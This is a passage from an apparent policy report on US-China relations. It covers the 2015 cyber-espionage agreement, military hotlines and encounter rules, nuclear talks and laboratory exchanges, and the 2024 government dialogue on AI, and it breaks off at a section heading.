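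The timing of the public exposure and the indictments best matches the start of the decline. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and then ran FireEye, partly credited both, although he had an interest in stressing his own company's report. The army's formal reorganisation came too late to have started the decline. But Xi had been campaigning against corruption since late 2012, and FireEye thought this had discouraged officers from using state resources for their own purposes.

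Concealment probably also explains part of the fall. Army hackers had been careless enough to check their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the network they used for attacks, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that China had probably moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to narrower targets. Hackers who took everything and sorted it later had often picked up commercial data along with the technical designs they wanted. Narrower targeting would reduce commercial theft even if China had not decided to keep its promise.

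The agreement's effect is hard to separate from that of the threatened sanctions, because China made the promise largely to avoid them. Together, the agreement and the threat probably further reduced commercial hacking, which was already declining. The earlier working group contributed little, since China had suspended it before most of the decline.

### The accusations of 2018

In the March 2018 report that led to the tariffs, USTR also accused the Chinese government of hacking American companies "for over a decade", as quoted by Asia Times. Most of that decade came before the agreement, so the accusation does not show that China violated it. But in November USTR found that China had not changed its practices. The same month Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year. He also said that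 the number of attacks had dropped dramatically after 2015.

In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, with hacking several firms. They accused the three of stealing satellite navigation technology from Trimble, an American company, between December 2015 and March 2016, as the ministerial dialogue was getting started.

In December 2018 prosecutors charged two members of a group called APT10, who they said worked with China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. The indictment alleged that from about 2014 APT10 had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers and used that access to reach clients in at least 12 countries. Such attacks make any count of break-ins unreliable, because one entry can open the networks of many companies. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, accused China of violating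 its 2015 commitment.

China rejected all of this and repeated that it had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. It also had less to gain from restraint than in 2015, because the United States was already imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over hacking.

### Private companies as inspectors

The agreement provided no means of verification, so security companies unofficially monitored compliance. They did not need China's permission because the evidence was on their customers' computers. They could also publish details that intelligence agencies preferred to keep secret, and competitors could check their findings. The accounting firm PwC and the defence company BAE Systems described APT10's operation in April 2017, twenty months before the United States brought charges.

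But these companies could establish that a break-in had happened much more easily than they could tell who ordered it or why. Without evidence linking a theft to the Chinese government, proof of the theft did not prove a breach of the agreement. FireEye identified hacking groups from their tools, working hours, language settings and choice of targets, and never expected to find a "smoking gun". It thought the 72 groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and doubted that the state directed them all equally. In the Boyusec case, private researchers had linked the company to the Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government.

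Publishing the evidence also made the next case harder to build. After a report in late 2014 exposed one group's favourite tool, the group developed replacements, some designed to avoid detection.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

Hackers have become harder to find. In September 2025 Mandiant, by then part of Google, reported that suspected Chinese hackers had spent an average of 393 days inside the networks of American law firms, software companies and other businesses before anyone noticed. Some were probably looking for trade secrets, and others for security information or software flaws.

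The most serious American accusations are now about hacking that the 2015 promise does not cover. One Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, spied on Americans through their telephone companies. Another, Volt Typhoon, hid in the networks of power, water and transport companies, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a war. China denies involvement and makes similar charges against the United States. In April 2025, police in Harbin said they were seeking three alleged NSA agents over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games.

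Washington has also become less consistent about the distinction it persuaded Xi to accept. In June 2025, when a Fox News interviewer asked Trump about Chinese hacking of telephone networks and theft of intellectual property, he answered that the United States did the same to China. The threat of sanctions had brought Meng to Washington in 2015, but in December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Trump's administration had dropped plans to sanction the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, to avoid endangering the trade truce.

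None of the standing channels opened in 2026 is devoted to hacking. The 2015 promise may not cover a newer American complaint, that Chinese companies copy American AI models by training their own models on the American models' answers, because such copying does not require breaking into a network.

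## Military channels and hotlines

American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence near China's coast. They normally stay outside its territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast, but enter its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200. The United States holds that any country's military may operate in that zone. China wants the patrols to stop and sends ships and fighters to meet them. Since 1998 the two militaries have negotiated several agreements meant to keep these encounters safe and to let commanders talk if something goes wrong.

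### What the agreements require

The oldest military channel, set up by the Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), requires little more than meetings. Under the agreement, better known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an admiral or general from each side leads a delegation to an annual meeting of two or three days. Both sides must accept every agenda item. They can also form working groups of specialists or agree to hold a special meeting. A side that cannot take part only has to say so in writing, and either side can end the agreement with three months' notice.

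The agreement contains no rules for encounters and no way to communicate in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* calls it an arrangement "to talk about talking". The two navies took eight years to hold their first joint exercise under it, a search and rescue drill in 2006. Arguments about whether American ships should be in the area at all kept blocking discussion of safety, so in 2005 officials began separate talks on policy. These became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, usually led by a US deputy assistant secretary of defence and a Chinese general. They are also annual in principle. The Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025) counts the December 2025 round as the nineteenth.

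The two militaries agreed on actual rules in 2014, after two close calls. In December 2013 a Chinese warship nearly collided with the USS Cowpens, and in August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew within about 50 feet of an American patrol plane. Xi Jinping had already suggested such measures to Barack Obama in 2013. Officers from both sides held five week-long meetings, according to Andrew Erickson's *When Eagle Meets Dragon*, and in November 2014 the two defence ministries signed two memoranda.

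One memorandum covers encounters between ships and aircraft. It relies largely on existing international rules, such as the convention on preventing collisions at sea and a code that Pacific navies adopted in April 2014. The 2014 text had detailed rules only for ships. In September 2015, the two sides added rules for aircraft, which pilots should follow "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as quoted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015).

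The other is the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014). Its first two annexes provided for voluntary briefings on defence policy papers and voluntary invitations to watch exercises. Despite the memorandum's name, they did not require either side to announce a missile test or a large exercise. The United States wanted to add notice of ballistic missile launches next.

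The American legal scholars Kraska and Pedrozo argued in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law* that the air rules were worse than having none. International law already required military pilots to fly with due regard for other aircraft. The new text said only that they "should" do so, encouraged but did not require radio contact, and let each country use its own rules on safe distance. It also said that the intercepted plane should avoid reckless manoeuvres, which Kraska and Pedrozo thought would help China blame a slow American aircraft for a collision with a fast fighter.

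Officers who used the rules were more positive. In 2015 US military officials told MarineLink that the agreements had helped prevent further incidents as severe as those of 2013 and 2014. That was a short period to judge by, and in September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the USS Decatur in the South China Sea.

### How to arrange a call

The two presidents have had a hotline since 1998. The United States proposed one for defence leaders in 2004, and China agreed to it in principle only in November 2007. The two sides signed an agreement in February 2008 and first used the line that May, to discuss American relief flights after the Sichuan earthquake.

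A call on this line takes paperwork. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out the steps:

- The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal naming both speakers, the reason for the call and a time, normally 48 hours ahead.
- The other side should answer yes or no in writing within 24 hours.
- If the two cannot agree on a time, either may propose a more junior speaker.
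- In a crisis the caller can skip the advance notice, and the other side may offer a substitute if the requested person is unavailable.

The procedure is voluntary, so a prompt written refusal complies with it. The two sides are supposed to review all proposed calls once a year, when they can complain about refusals but cannot prevent them.

### The collision of 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane more than 75 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China detained the 24 crew members for 11 days.

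The presidential hotline and the maritime agreement both existed by the time of the collision, but immediately afterward neither the Chinese military nor the foreign ministry answered or returned calls from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Prueher was unusually well placed to reach Chinese officers. He was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific, and on a visit in 1997 he had told a Chinese naval officer that he wished he'd had the officer's telephone number during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96.

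Diplomats eventually settled the matter through the embassy. China's leader, Jiang Zemin, had demanded an apology, and Prueher gave China a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. China then released the crew. The militaries held a special maritime meeting that September and their regular annual one the following April. After the collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted contact by cancelling ship visits and requiring approval for each military exchange.

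### The balloon of 2023

In early 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. The US government said it was for spying, while China called it a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. The same day, Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe.

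China refused, and its defence ministry later said this was because the United States had used force against a civilian aircraft and had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had already postponed a trip to Beijing, but he met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later. The refusal did not lead to anything worse, but this was an easy case because the balloon carried no crew and China had no forces nearby that might have fired back.

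### Why calls go unanswered

Chinese officials sometimes cannot speak for their government. The defence minister does not command the armed forces, and officers who do hold commands need political approval before giving an American the Chinese position. They may also not yet know what that position is. When Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, visited Beijing in January 2011 and asked President Hu Jintao about a Chinese stealth fighter test, Hu seemed surprised. An officer who answers before the leadership has settled its account of an incident risks contradicting that account.

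Officials may also refuse a call deliberately, to show anger. Kurt Campbell, a former US assistant secretary of state, argued in 2014 that China deters opponents by keeping them uncertain, whereas the United States prefers to display its strength. If he is right, a working hotline would reduce the uncertainty that China wants American commanders to feel.

The 2001 case fits either explanation, since Chinese leaders were still deciding how to respond. The 2023 refusal looks more deliberate, because the ministry gave a political reason for it. The two militaries had used the line for routine talks for years, so the telephone was not the problem.

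In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, also used the line on 30 October to tell his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, that the US was not planning one. He called again after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Li took both calls. China had an interest in hearing Milley's message, whereas Austin's call would have been about an American action that China wanted to protest. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether Milley's calls changed its plans.

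The two militaries had opened a crisis communications working group on 28 and 29 October, just before the first of those calls. According to Defense-Aerospace (2020), they agreed that it was important to communicate promptly in a crisis and to review it afterwards. The group included officers from China's joint staff and its Southern Theater Command, which covers the South China Sea. These officers were closer to operations than the usual foreign affairs officials.

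### The suspensions of August 2022

Before Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China had stopped military exchanges with the United States several times over disputes about the island, including after American arms sales in 2008 and 2010. Its response to her visit was wider. On 5 August, three days after she landed, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China was cancelling three military channels and suspending five kinds of civilian cooperation.

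| Channel | China's action | First return |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | Cancelled | Video call in September 2024 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Maritime safety meetings | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Climate talks | Suspended | After the leaders met in November 2022 |
| Cooperation against drugs | Suspended | Agreed in November 2023; working group met in January 2024 |
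| Return of illegal migrants | Suspended | Large deportation flight in June 2024 |
| Legal help in criminal cases | Suspended | Ministers discussed police cooperation in February 2024 |
| Action against transnational crime | Suspended | Same meeting |

The list of suspensions did not include the defence telephone link, but UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* states that Beijing suspended it too. The refused call of 2023 shows that the link was of little use for a time. Embassies and military attachés kept working, however, and Austin met Wei in Cambodia in November 2022. Three weeks after the suspensions, the two governments signed an agreement letting American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without it, those companies risked losing their American listings, so China had a strong reason to keep that issue separate.

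The military channels resumed after Joe Biden and Xi met in California on 15 November 2023. China had removed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, the month before, which ended the dispute over American sanctions on him. The two countries' top military officers spoke in December, and the policy talks resumed in January. The maritime working group met in Honolulu in April 2024 for the first time since December 2021, according to the Department of Defense's *Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) Working Group* (2024).

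China has since been more selective about which talks it calls off. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In November it refused a meeting between defence ministers for the same reason, but that month's maritime talks went ahead, as Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *US-China Maritime Military Consultative Agreement (MMCA) 2024* notes. The maritime meetings may be easier to keep because they are low-level and attract little attention, so cancelling them sends a weaker signal.

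### Counting unsafe intercepts

In October 2023 the Pentagon announced that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft in the previous two years, more than in the decade before that. Including intercepts of allied aircraft, the total was close to 300. The Pentagon released photographs and videos of some of them. That month, a Chinese fighter came within about 10 feet of an American B-52 bomber at night.

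The behaviour then seems to have improved. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2023 that the dangerous intercepts appeared to have stopped after the leaders' summit. A year later, the Pentagon's annual report on China's military also described a decline in unsafe behaviour, though not an end to it.

The dates don't fit well with the idea that restoring the channels caused the improvement. The two-year count began in autumn 2021, when the maritime and policy channels were still open, so the problem was already growing before China cancelled them. Aquilino reported the improvement four months before the maritime talks resumed. It seems more likely that Chinese leaders wanted better relations, so they told their pilots to be careful and reopened the talks.

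The numbers are also a weak measure. The Pentagon decided which intercepts to count, and it published the total while pressing China to resume talks. It gave no comparable count for the period after the summit and did not report how many American flights took place. A Beijing research group, the South China Sea Probing Initiative, estimated that the United States flew about 1,000 reconnaissance sorties over the South China Sea in 2023. If that estimate and the Pentagon's count are both roughly right, most flights passed without an intercept that the Pentagon considered dangerous.

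The evidence that the 2014 rules helped has similar problems. VERA Files' *U.S., China agree to avoid unintended war* cites Bonnie Glaser's observation in 2015 that unsafe intercepts had continued but become less frequent over the previous year. The rules may have contributed to the decline, but Beijing may also have restrained its pilots after the embarrassment of August 2014.

### Safety for whom

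American officials treat an unsafe encounter as an accident that both sides should want to avoid. They expect ships and aircraft to meet, so they want crews to know what distance to keep and what to say by radio. Many Chinese officials object that most of the encounters happen near China, so rules that make them safer mainly help the side that came to spy. American negotiators recall Chinese counterparts comparing such rules to seat belts for a speeding driver.

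At a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu was asked about a near-collision in the Taiwan Strait. He bluntly gave the Chinese view that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China, and he advised other countries to mind their own business. At a maritime meeting in 2010, Chinese officers had argued that a collision could not be an accident and would be the fault of the United States for being in the area.

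The 2014 memorandum avoided the dispute by leaving each side's view of the law unchanged. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) called it a step forward but expected more incidents because the legal disagreement remained. The National Interest's *MOUs* noted that the rules largely restated existing ones and did not require the US Navy to operate differently. China was being asked to change its behaviour without getting the withdrawal it wanted.

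China did gain recognition as an equal in return. Zhou Bo, a Chinese officer, welcomed this in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), since the Chinese military was still much weaker than the US military. Kraska and Pedrozo also thought China wanted the air rules as a mark of great-power status, but they considered that a reason for Washington not to sign.

China's legal position has become harder to maintain as its navy has grown. Chinese ships operated in the American exclusive economic zones around Hawaii and Guam in 2012 without asking permission, and in 2014 China sent an intelligence ship near Hawaii during a naval exercise to which it had been invited. More such patrols could give China a greater interest in protecting ships far from home. But American surveillance near China is still much more frequent than Chinese surveillance near the United States.

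China also has a simpler interest in safety, since the only person who died in the 2001 collision was Chinese. In November 2025 the two militaries reviewed "typical cases" of recent encounters to help their crews behave more professionally, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. Officers can discuss how to handle these encounters without agreeing on whether American forces should be there. China repeated its opposition to American "close-in reconnaissance" after the next round in May 2026, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026).

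### The unfinished memorandum of 2026

In autumn 2025 Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, and Dong Jun, China's defence minister, agreed to set up more military channels. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads US Indo-Pacific Command, did not meet General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theater Command until late August 2026, in Canada. Yang's forces operate around Taiwan, so he is one of the officers Paparo would most need to reach in a crisis there.

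On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, China's foreign ministry announced that the two militaries would soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. The White House did not include the memorandum in its list of results. According to UDN's *中美兩軍擬簽危機溝通備忘錄 北京稱將「盡快」完成*, China did not specify whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for existing ones or define the events that should trigger a call.

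The crisis communications working group discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It was only the group's fourth meeting in six years, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The United States sent Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and China sent Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in its military cooperation office. Neither official could commit their government to much. The maritime talks in Shanghai two weeks later brought together officers closer to the encounters, including representatives of the US Pacific Fleet, air force and coastguard.

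The memorandum was still unfinished in early December. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much it should cover, according to World Journal's *防台海擦槍走火？*, relaying reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. Beijing seems keen to finish it. The roles were reversed in 2004, when Washington wanted a defence hotline and China hesitated. A Chinese analyst quoted in the same report said the existing groups could handle a close encounter between ships or planes but were too junior for a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons.

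A visit to China by Hegseth or Paparo might help settle the text. Sources told the *South China Morning Post* that Washington had been preparing a visit by Hegseth for months, according to The Korea Times. If Paparo goes, he will be the first head of US forces in the region to visit China since 2015.

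## Nuclear talks and exchanges between weapons laboratories

The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their nuclear missiles by treaty in 1972. The United States and China have never agreed on such a limit, and their officials have rarely met to discuss nuclear weapons. In the 1990s, however, scientists from the laboratories that design the two countries' warheads worked together on guarding nuclear material and monitoring a ban on nuclear tests.

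### The argument over numbers

China's nuclear arsenal is much smaller than America's, but it is growing quickly. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, cites estimates of about 5,200 American warheads (including some awaiting dismantlement), 5,450 Russian ones and perhaps 600 Chinese ones. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s as recently as 2020, and the US government expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030.

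China argues that the countries with the most nuclear weapons should cut first. *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020), by two American participants in unofficial talks with China, describes how China's demands have changed. In 1982 China wanted the two superpowers to halve their arsenals and stop making and testing nuclear weapons. By 1995 it also wanted them to give up missile defences and short-range nuclear weapons and to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. More recently it has said only that it will join "when conditions are ripe". Since 1982 the United States and Russia have cut their stockpiles by far more than half.

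China also relies on secrecy for protection. It has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so enough of its missiles must survive an attack to strike back. An attacker who doesn't know how many missiles China has, or where they are, can't be confident of destroying them all. Arms control treaties usually require each country to declare its weapons and admit inspectors, which Chinese planners see as handing over a list of targets. They also worry that American missile defences could stop the few missiles that survived.

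American officials see China's nuclear secrecy as dangerous because, if they cannot tell what China is building, they have to plan for the worst. That could lead to an arms race or a fatal misjudgement in a crisis. They point out that even the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections. Chinese experts answer that the Soviet Union could take that risk because its arsenal matched the American one. The United States also has a newer reason to want China in the talks. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026, and a replacement without China would limit American forces while China's kept growing.

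Washington also refuses to take a step that China wants, which is to accept "mutual vulnerability". The term means that each country can devastate the other and neither will try to escape this. American participants in the unofficial talks conceded that mutual vulnerability already existed, but said no president could admit this to Congress or to allies such as Japan.

A numerical limit may be easier to agree on than to verify. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would probably stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it filled every launcher it has. China could therefore accept that limit without giving up anything soon, but the United States and Russia would still want to check its numbers.

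### Weapons scientists work together

The laboratory exchange grew out of personal contacts. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to China's weapons programme, first visited Los Alamos in 1978. In 1990 he arranged for a Los Alamos group to see Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The US State Department approved a formal programme in July 1994.

The American weapons laboratories Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia took part in the exchanges. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, joined later. When Hecker visited the academy in October 1994, he did not know that it was testing a nuclear device that week. The academy's scientists wanted to cooperate on basic physics, but Washington allowed cooperation only on arms control and preventing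 the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials from six agencies supervised the work.

Joint projects began in 1997. One concerned the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which both countries had signed in 1996 and which relies on a worldwide network of sensors. American and Chinese scientists compared computer models for tracing airborne material back to its source. But the Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests turned down a joint study of tremors from mine blasts. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998), an account by the manager of Sandia's China programmes, says the institute feared that the data would help outsiders calculate the power of past Chinese nuclear explosions.

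The largest project was about accounting for nuclear material. A few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a bomb, so a storage site needs a way to track its material as well as guards. Its staff measure the radiation from each container to check what is inside without opening it, and enter the result in a database. Door controls and sensors record who comes in and whether anything moves. If the measurements don't match the records, some material may be missing.

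In June 1998 the two sides demonstrated such a system for a week at the civilian institute near Beijing, in a vault holding real nuclear material. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and the measuring instruments, and the Americans supplied the sensors, alarm display and accounting software. Chinese officials and managers from the nuclear industry, who would decide whether to use such systems, attended the demonstration.

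This built some practical trust. Scientists from both sides had worked together on the specifications and drafted a shared glossary. In 1997, 18 academy scientists had travelled 28 hours to Beijing for a workshop on export controls. The US embassy considered the workshop its only access to the military side of China's nuclear complex. The next steps were to include a joint system for tracking shipments of nuclear material, and perhaps accounting equipment at a working nuclear site. But neither side had opened a weapons store to the other or revealed how much nuclear material it had.

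### The Cox report

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had details of the W88, an advanced American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. A US House committee under Christopher Cox, formed in 1998 to investigate the transfer of missile and space technology, examined the case. It completed a classified report in January 1999 and released a public version that May. The chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* accuses China of stealing secrets about seven American warheads and lists "extensive interactions" with laboratory scientists among China's methods.

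China had obtained secrets. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded in April 1999 that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons work, though China had more likely used the information in its own designs than copied American warheads. This did not show that the secrets had leaked through the laboratory exchange. Livermore's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) stated that "elaborate controls" had governed the exchange from the start. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist at the centre of the scandal, was never charged with espionage. He pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him for his treatment in custody.

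Livermore and Hecker were defending their own institutions, but no public evidence contradicts them about the exchange. Hecker's account does give the critics a better argument. He thinks Chinese visitors wanted to learn how Americans organised weapons research more than particular secrets. China later rebuilt its academy along similar lines, and he now considers it competitive in most techniques for maintaining warheads without testing them. Secrecy rules could hardly have prevented such learning, although much of it also came through universities and published research.

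Accounts differ on who ended the exchange. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, writes in Roberts's *Taking Stock* (2020) that the American side halted it. Hecker recalls that China cut off the laboratories while Washington strongly discouraged contact.

An attempt to revive the laboratory exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote to propose new cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier work had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get his government to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". For Qian this was partly personal, because many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and thought less of the scientists who built their country's weapons. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration would provide the wording he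 wanted.

The Chinese academy kept working with Russian weapons institutes, but the Americans lost one of their few ways of learning about China's weapons complex, and their early discussions with its scientists on verifying the test ban ended. In 2026 a US official accused China of secretly conducting very small nuclear tests. Joint work on monitoring might have made that dispute easier to settle, although explosions that small are very hard to detect.

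### Security work that succeeded

Cooperation with China's civilian institutes recovered, because Qian's conditions did not apply to them. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities with radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from other sites. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Hecker believes this work made all of China's nuclear sites safer, but he admits that Americans aren't sure how much of it the military sites adopted, because they no longer had direct contact with those sites.

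The two countries also removed weapons-usable uranium from Africa. China had built small research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria, each fueled by about a kilogram of uranium enriched to around 90 percent. That is too little for a bomb, but a thief could combine it with material from elsewhere. American and Chinese specialists developed a replacement fuel that is unsuitable for weapons and first tried it in a Chinese reactor of the same type. With help from the International Atomic Energy Agency, they then converted the African reactors and returned the old fuel to China, from Ghana in August 2017 and from Nigeria in December 2018, during the tariff war.

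The talks clearly made a difference in this case. Without cooperation, the uranium would probably have stayed where it was for years, because China knew the reactors and could take back the fuel, while the United States had long experience converting such reactors and could help pay for the work. Neither country had to reveal anything about its own weapons, and international inspectors could confirm that the fuel had been removed.

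Even this kind of work has suffered. American and Chinese experts met at the training centre in July 2026, but NTI (2026), the American non-profit that co-hosted the meeting, said strategic competition had "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security.

### Fifteen years of unofficial talks

Since China would not hold regular official talks about nuclear strategy, the Pentagon paid for unofficial ones. Between 2004 and 2019, scholars, former officials and serving officers held 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, organised many of them. A Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on the meetings, according to Roberts.

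The participants took four or five years to agree on what basic words meant. To the Chinese participants, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, so they were alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. Officers from China's missile forces stayed away at first, then sat silently along the wall, and eventually presented papers.

In one exchange, Chinese participants suggested that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it, because the United States depended on them and would have to back down. The Americans replied that such an attack could escalate the conflict and might even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese participants seemed not to believe this, but both sides then studied the problem more seriously.

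By 2016 Chinese participants were also reporting that their military had orders to study how far the United States and Russia would need to cut their arsenals before China could join negotiations. Some said Beijing would accept "structured verification", meaning checks limited to the terms of a particular agreement, more easily than general openness. They also insisted that China would not try to match the American arsenal, but warned that it might build a larger force if it felt threatened. Santoro and Gromoll think the United States learned enough to justify the cost. Both took part, and Santoro helped organise the talks, so they are hardly neutral, but the details they report were hard to get elsewhere.

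Washington had always meant the unofficial talks to lead to official ones. China eventually argued that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. It then called off the 2018 session in Beijing, citing American sanctions on Li Shangfu and the military equipment department he headed at the time. No missile officers came to Hawaii in 2019, and China did not host another round that autumn. Chinese participants' complaints included trouble getting visas and harassment at American airports. The Pentagon agency formally ended its support in March 2020.

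Less regular talks continued, including a meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 where Chinese participants said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had reported that China would consider using nuclear weapons if defeat in a war over Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule, according to The Express Tribune.

### The official meeting of 2023

In 2006, Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to an official nuclear dialogue. The two governments held one seminar, at the Pentagon in April 2008, before China put off the next session over an American arms sale to Taiwan.

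Officials tried again on 6 November 2023, when Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, in Washington. The Americans asked for more openness about China's arsenal and proposed ways to reduce the risk of war, but made little progress. In July 2024, before a second round, China suspended the talks, again because of arms sales to Taiwan.

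Suspending the talks let Beijing protest without giving up much, since Washington wanted them more. Despite the suspension, the two presidents affirmed in November of that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### The three-way declaration of 2026

Donald Trump has wanted a nuclear agreement with both China and Russia since his first term. Tulsa Today reported that he raised three-way negotiations with Xi Jinping in September 2026. In October he offered to discuss "denuclearization" with Xi and Vladimir Putin. Business Standard's *Trump open to idea of joint meeting with Xi Jinping, Putin* reported that China's foreign ministry had just called such negotiations "neither fair, reasonable nor realistic" at this stage.

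Xi hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, the first time the three countries' leaders had met together. Their joint declaration states that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that the declaration does not mention cutting arsenals or set a date for talks. Trump sounded doubtful about disarmament, saying, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them."

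The sentence about nuclear war comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and China had already endorsed it in January 2022, along with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council. The promise of three-way talks is newer, and in it China agreed to discuss risks without committing itself to discuss numbers of weapons. At the meeting, Xi also called for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*.

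An agreement to announce missile launches in advance would be a modest first step, and the European Council on Foreign Relations considers it one of the more feasible options. Russia already has such agreements with both the United States and China. China also voluntarily warned Washington before long-range missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, so a three-way agreement would mainly make such warnings mandatory.

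## Government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The two governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them at their California summit six months earlier, according to Fudan University. There was no second round. Two years later Donald Trump and Xi started again, this time with their trade negotiators in charge.

### One meeting in Geneva

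Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the internet regulator.

The Americans wanted to compare how each government handled the risks of advanced AI. They also complained about misuse of the technology, including by China. Before the meeting, they had told reporters that they did not expect a joint statement and would not bargain over their technology restrictions. Those restrictions, which had cut China off from the best American AI chips since October 2022, were China's main concern, and it used the meeting to object to them. It also argued that the United Nations should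 be the main place for governing AI.

Afterwards, the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and both signalled that they wanted to continue. In August 2024, after Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, China spoke of holding a second round at a suitable time. No second round had taken place when Biden left office five months later, and Trump did not take up the idea.

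Neither government has fully explained why there was no second meeting. The most likely reason is that it would have repeated the first, since Washington did not intend to discuss chips and China had little reason to discuss its own AI risks without getting something in return. The American election also left little time. The two countries did cooperate at the United Nations that year by co-sponsoring each other's resolutions on AI, but neither resolution was binding.

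### Human control of nuclear weapons

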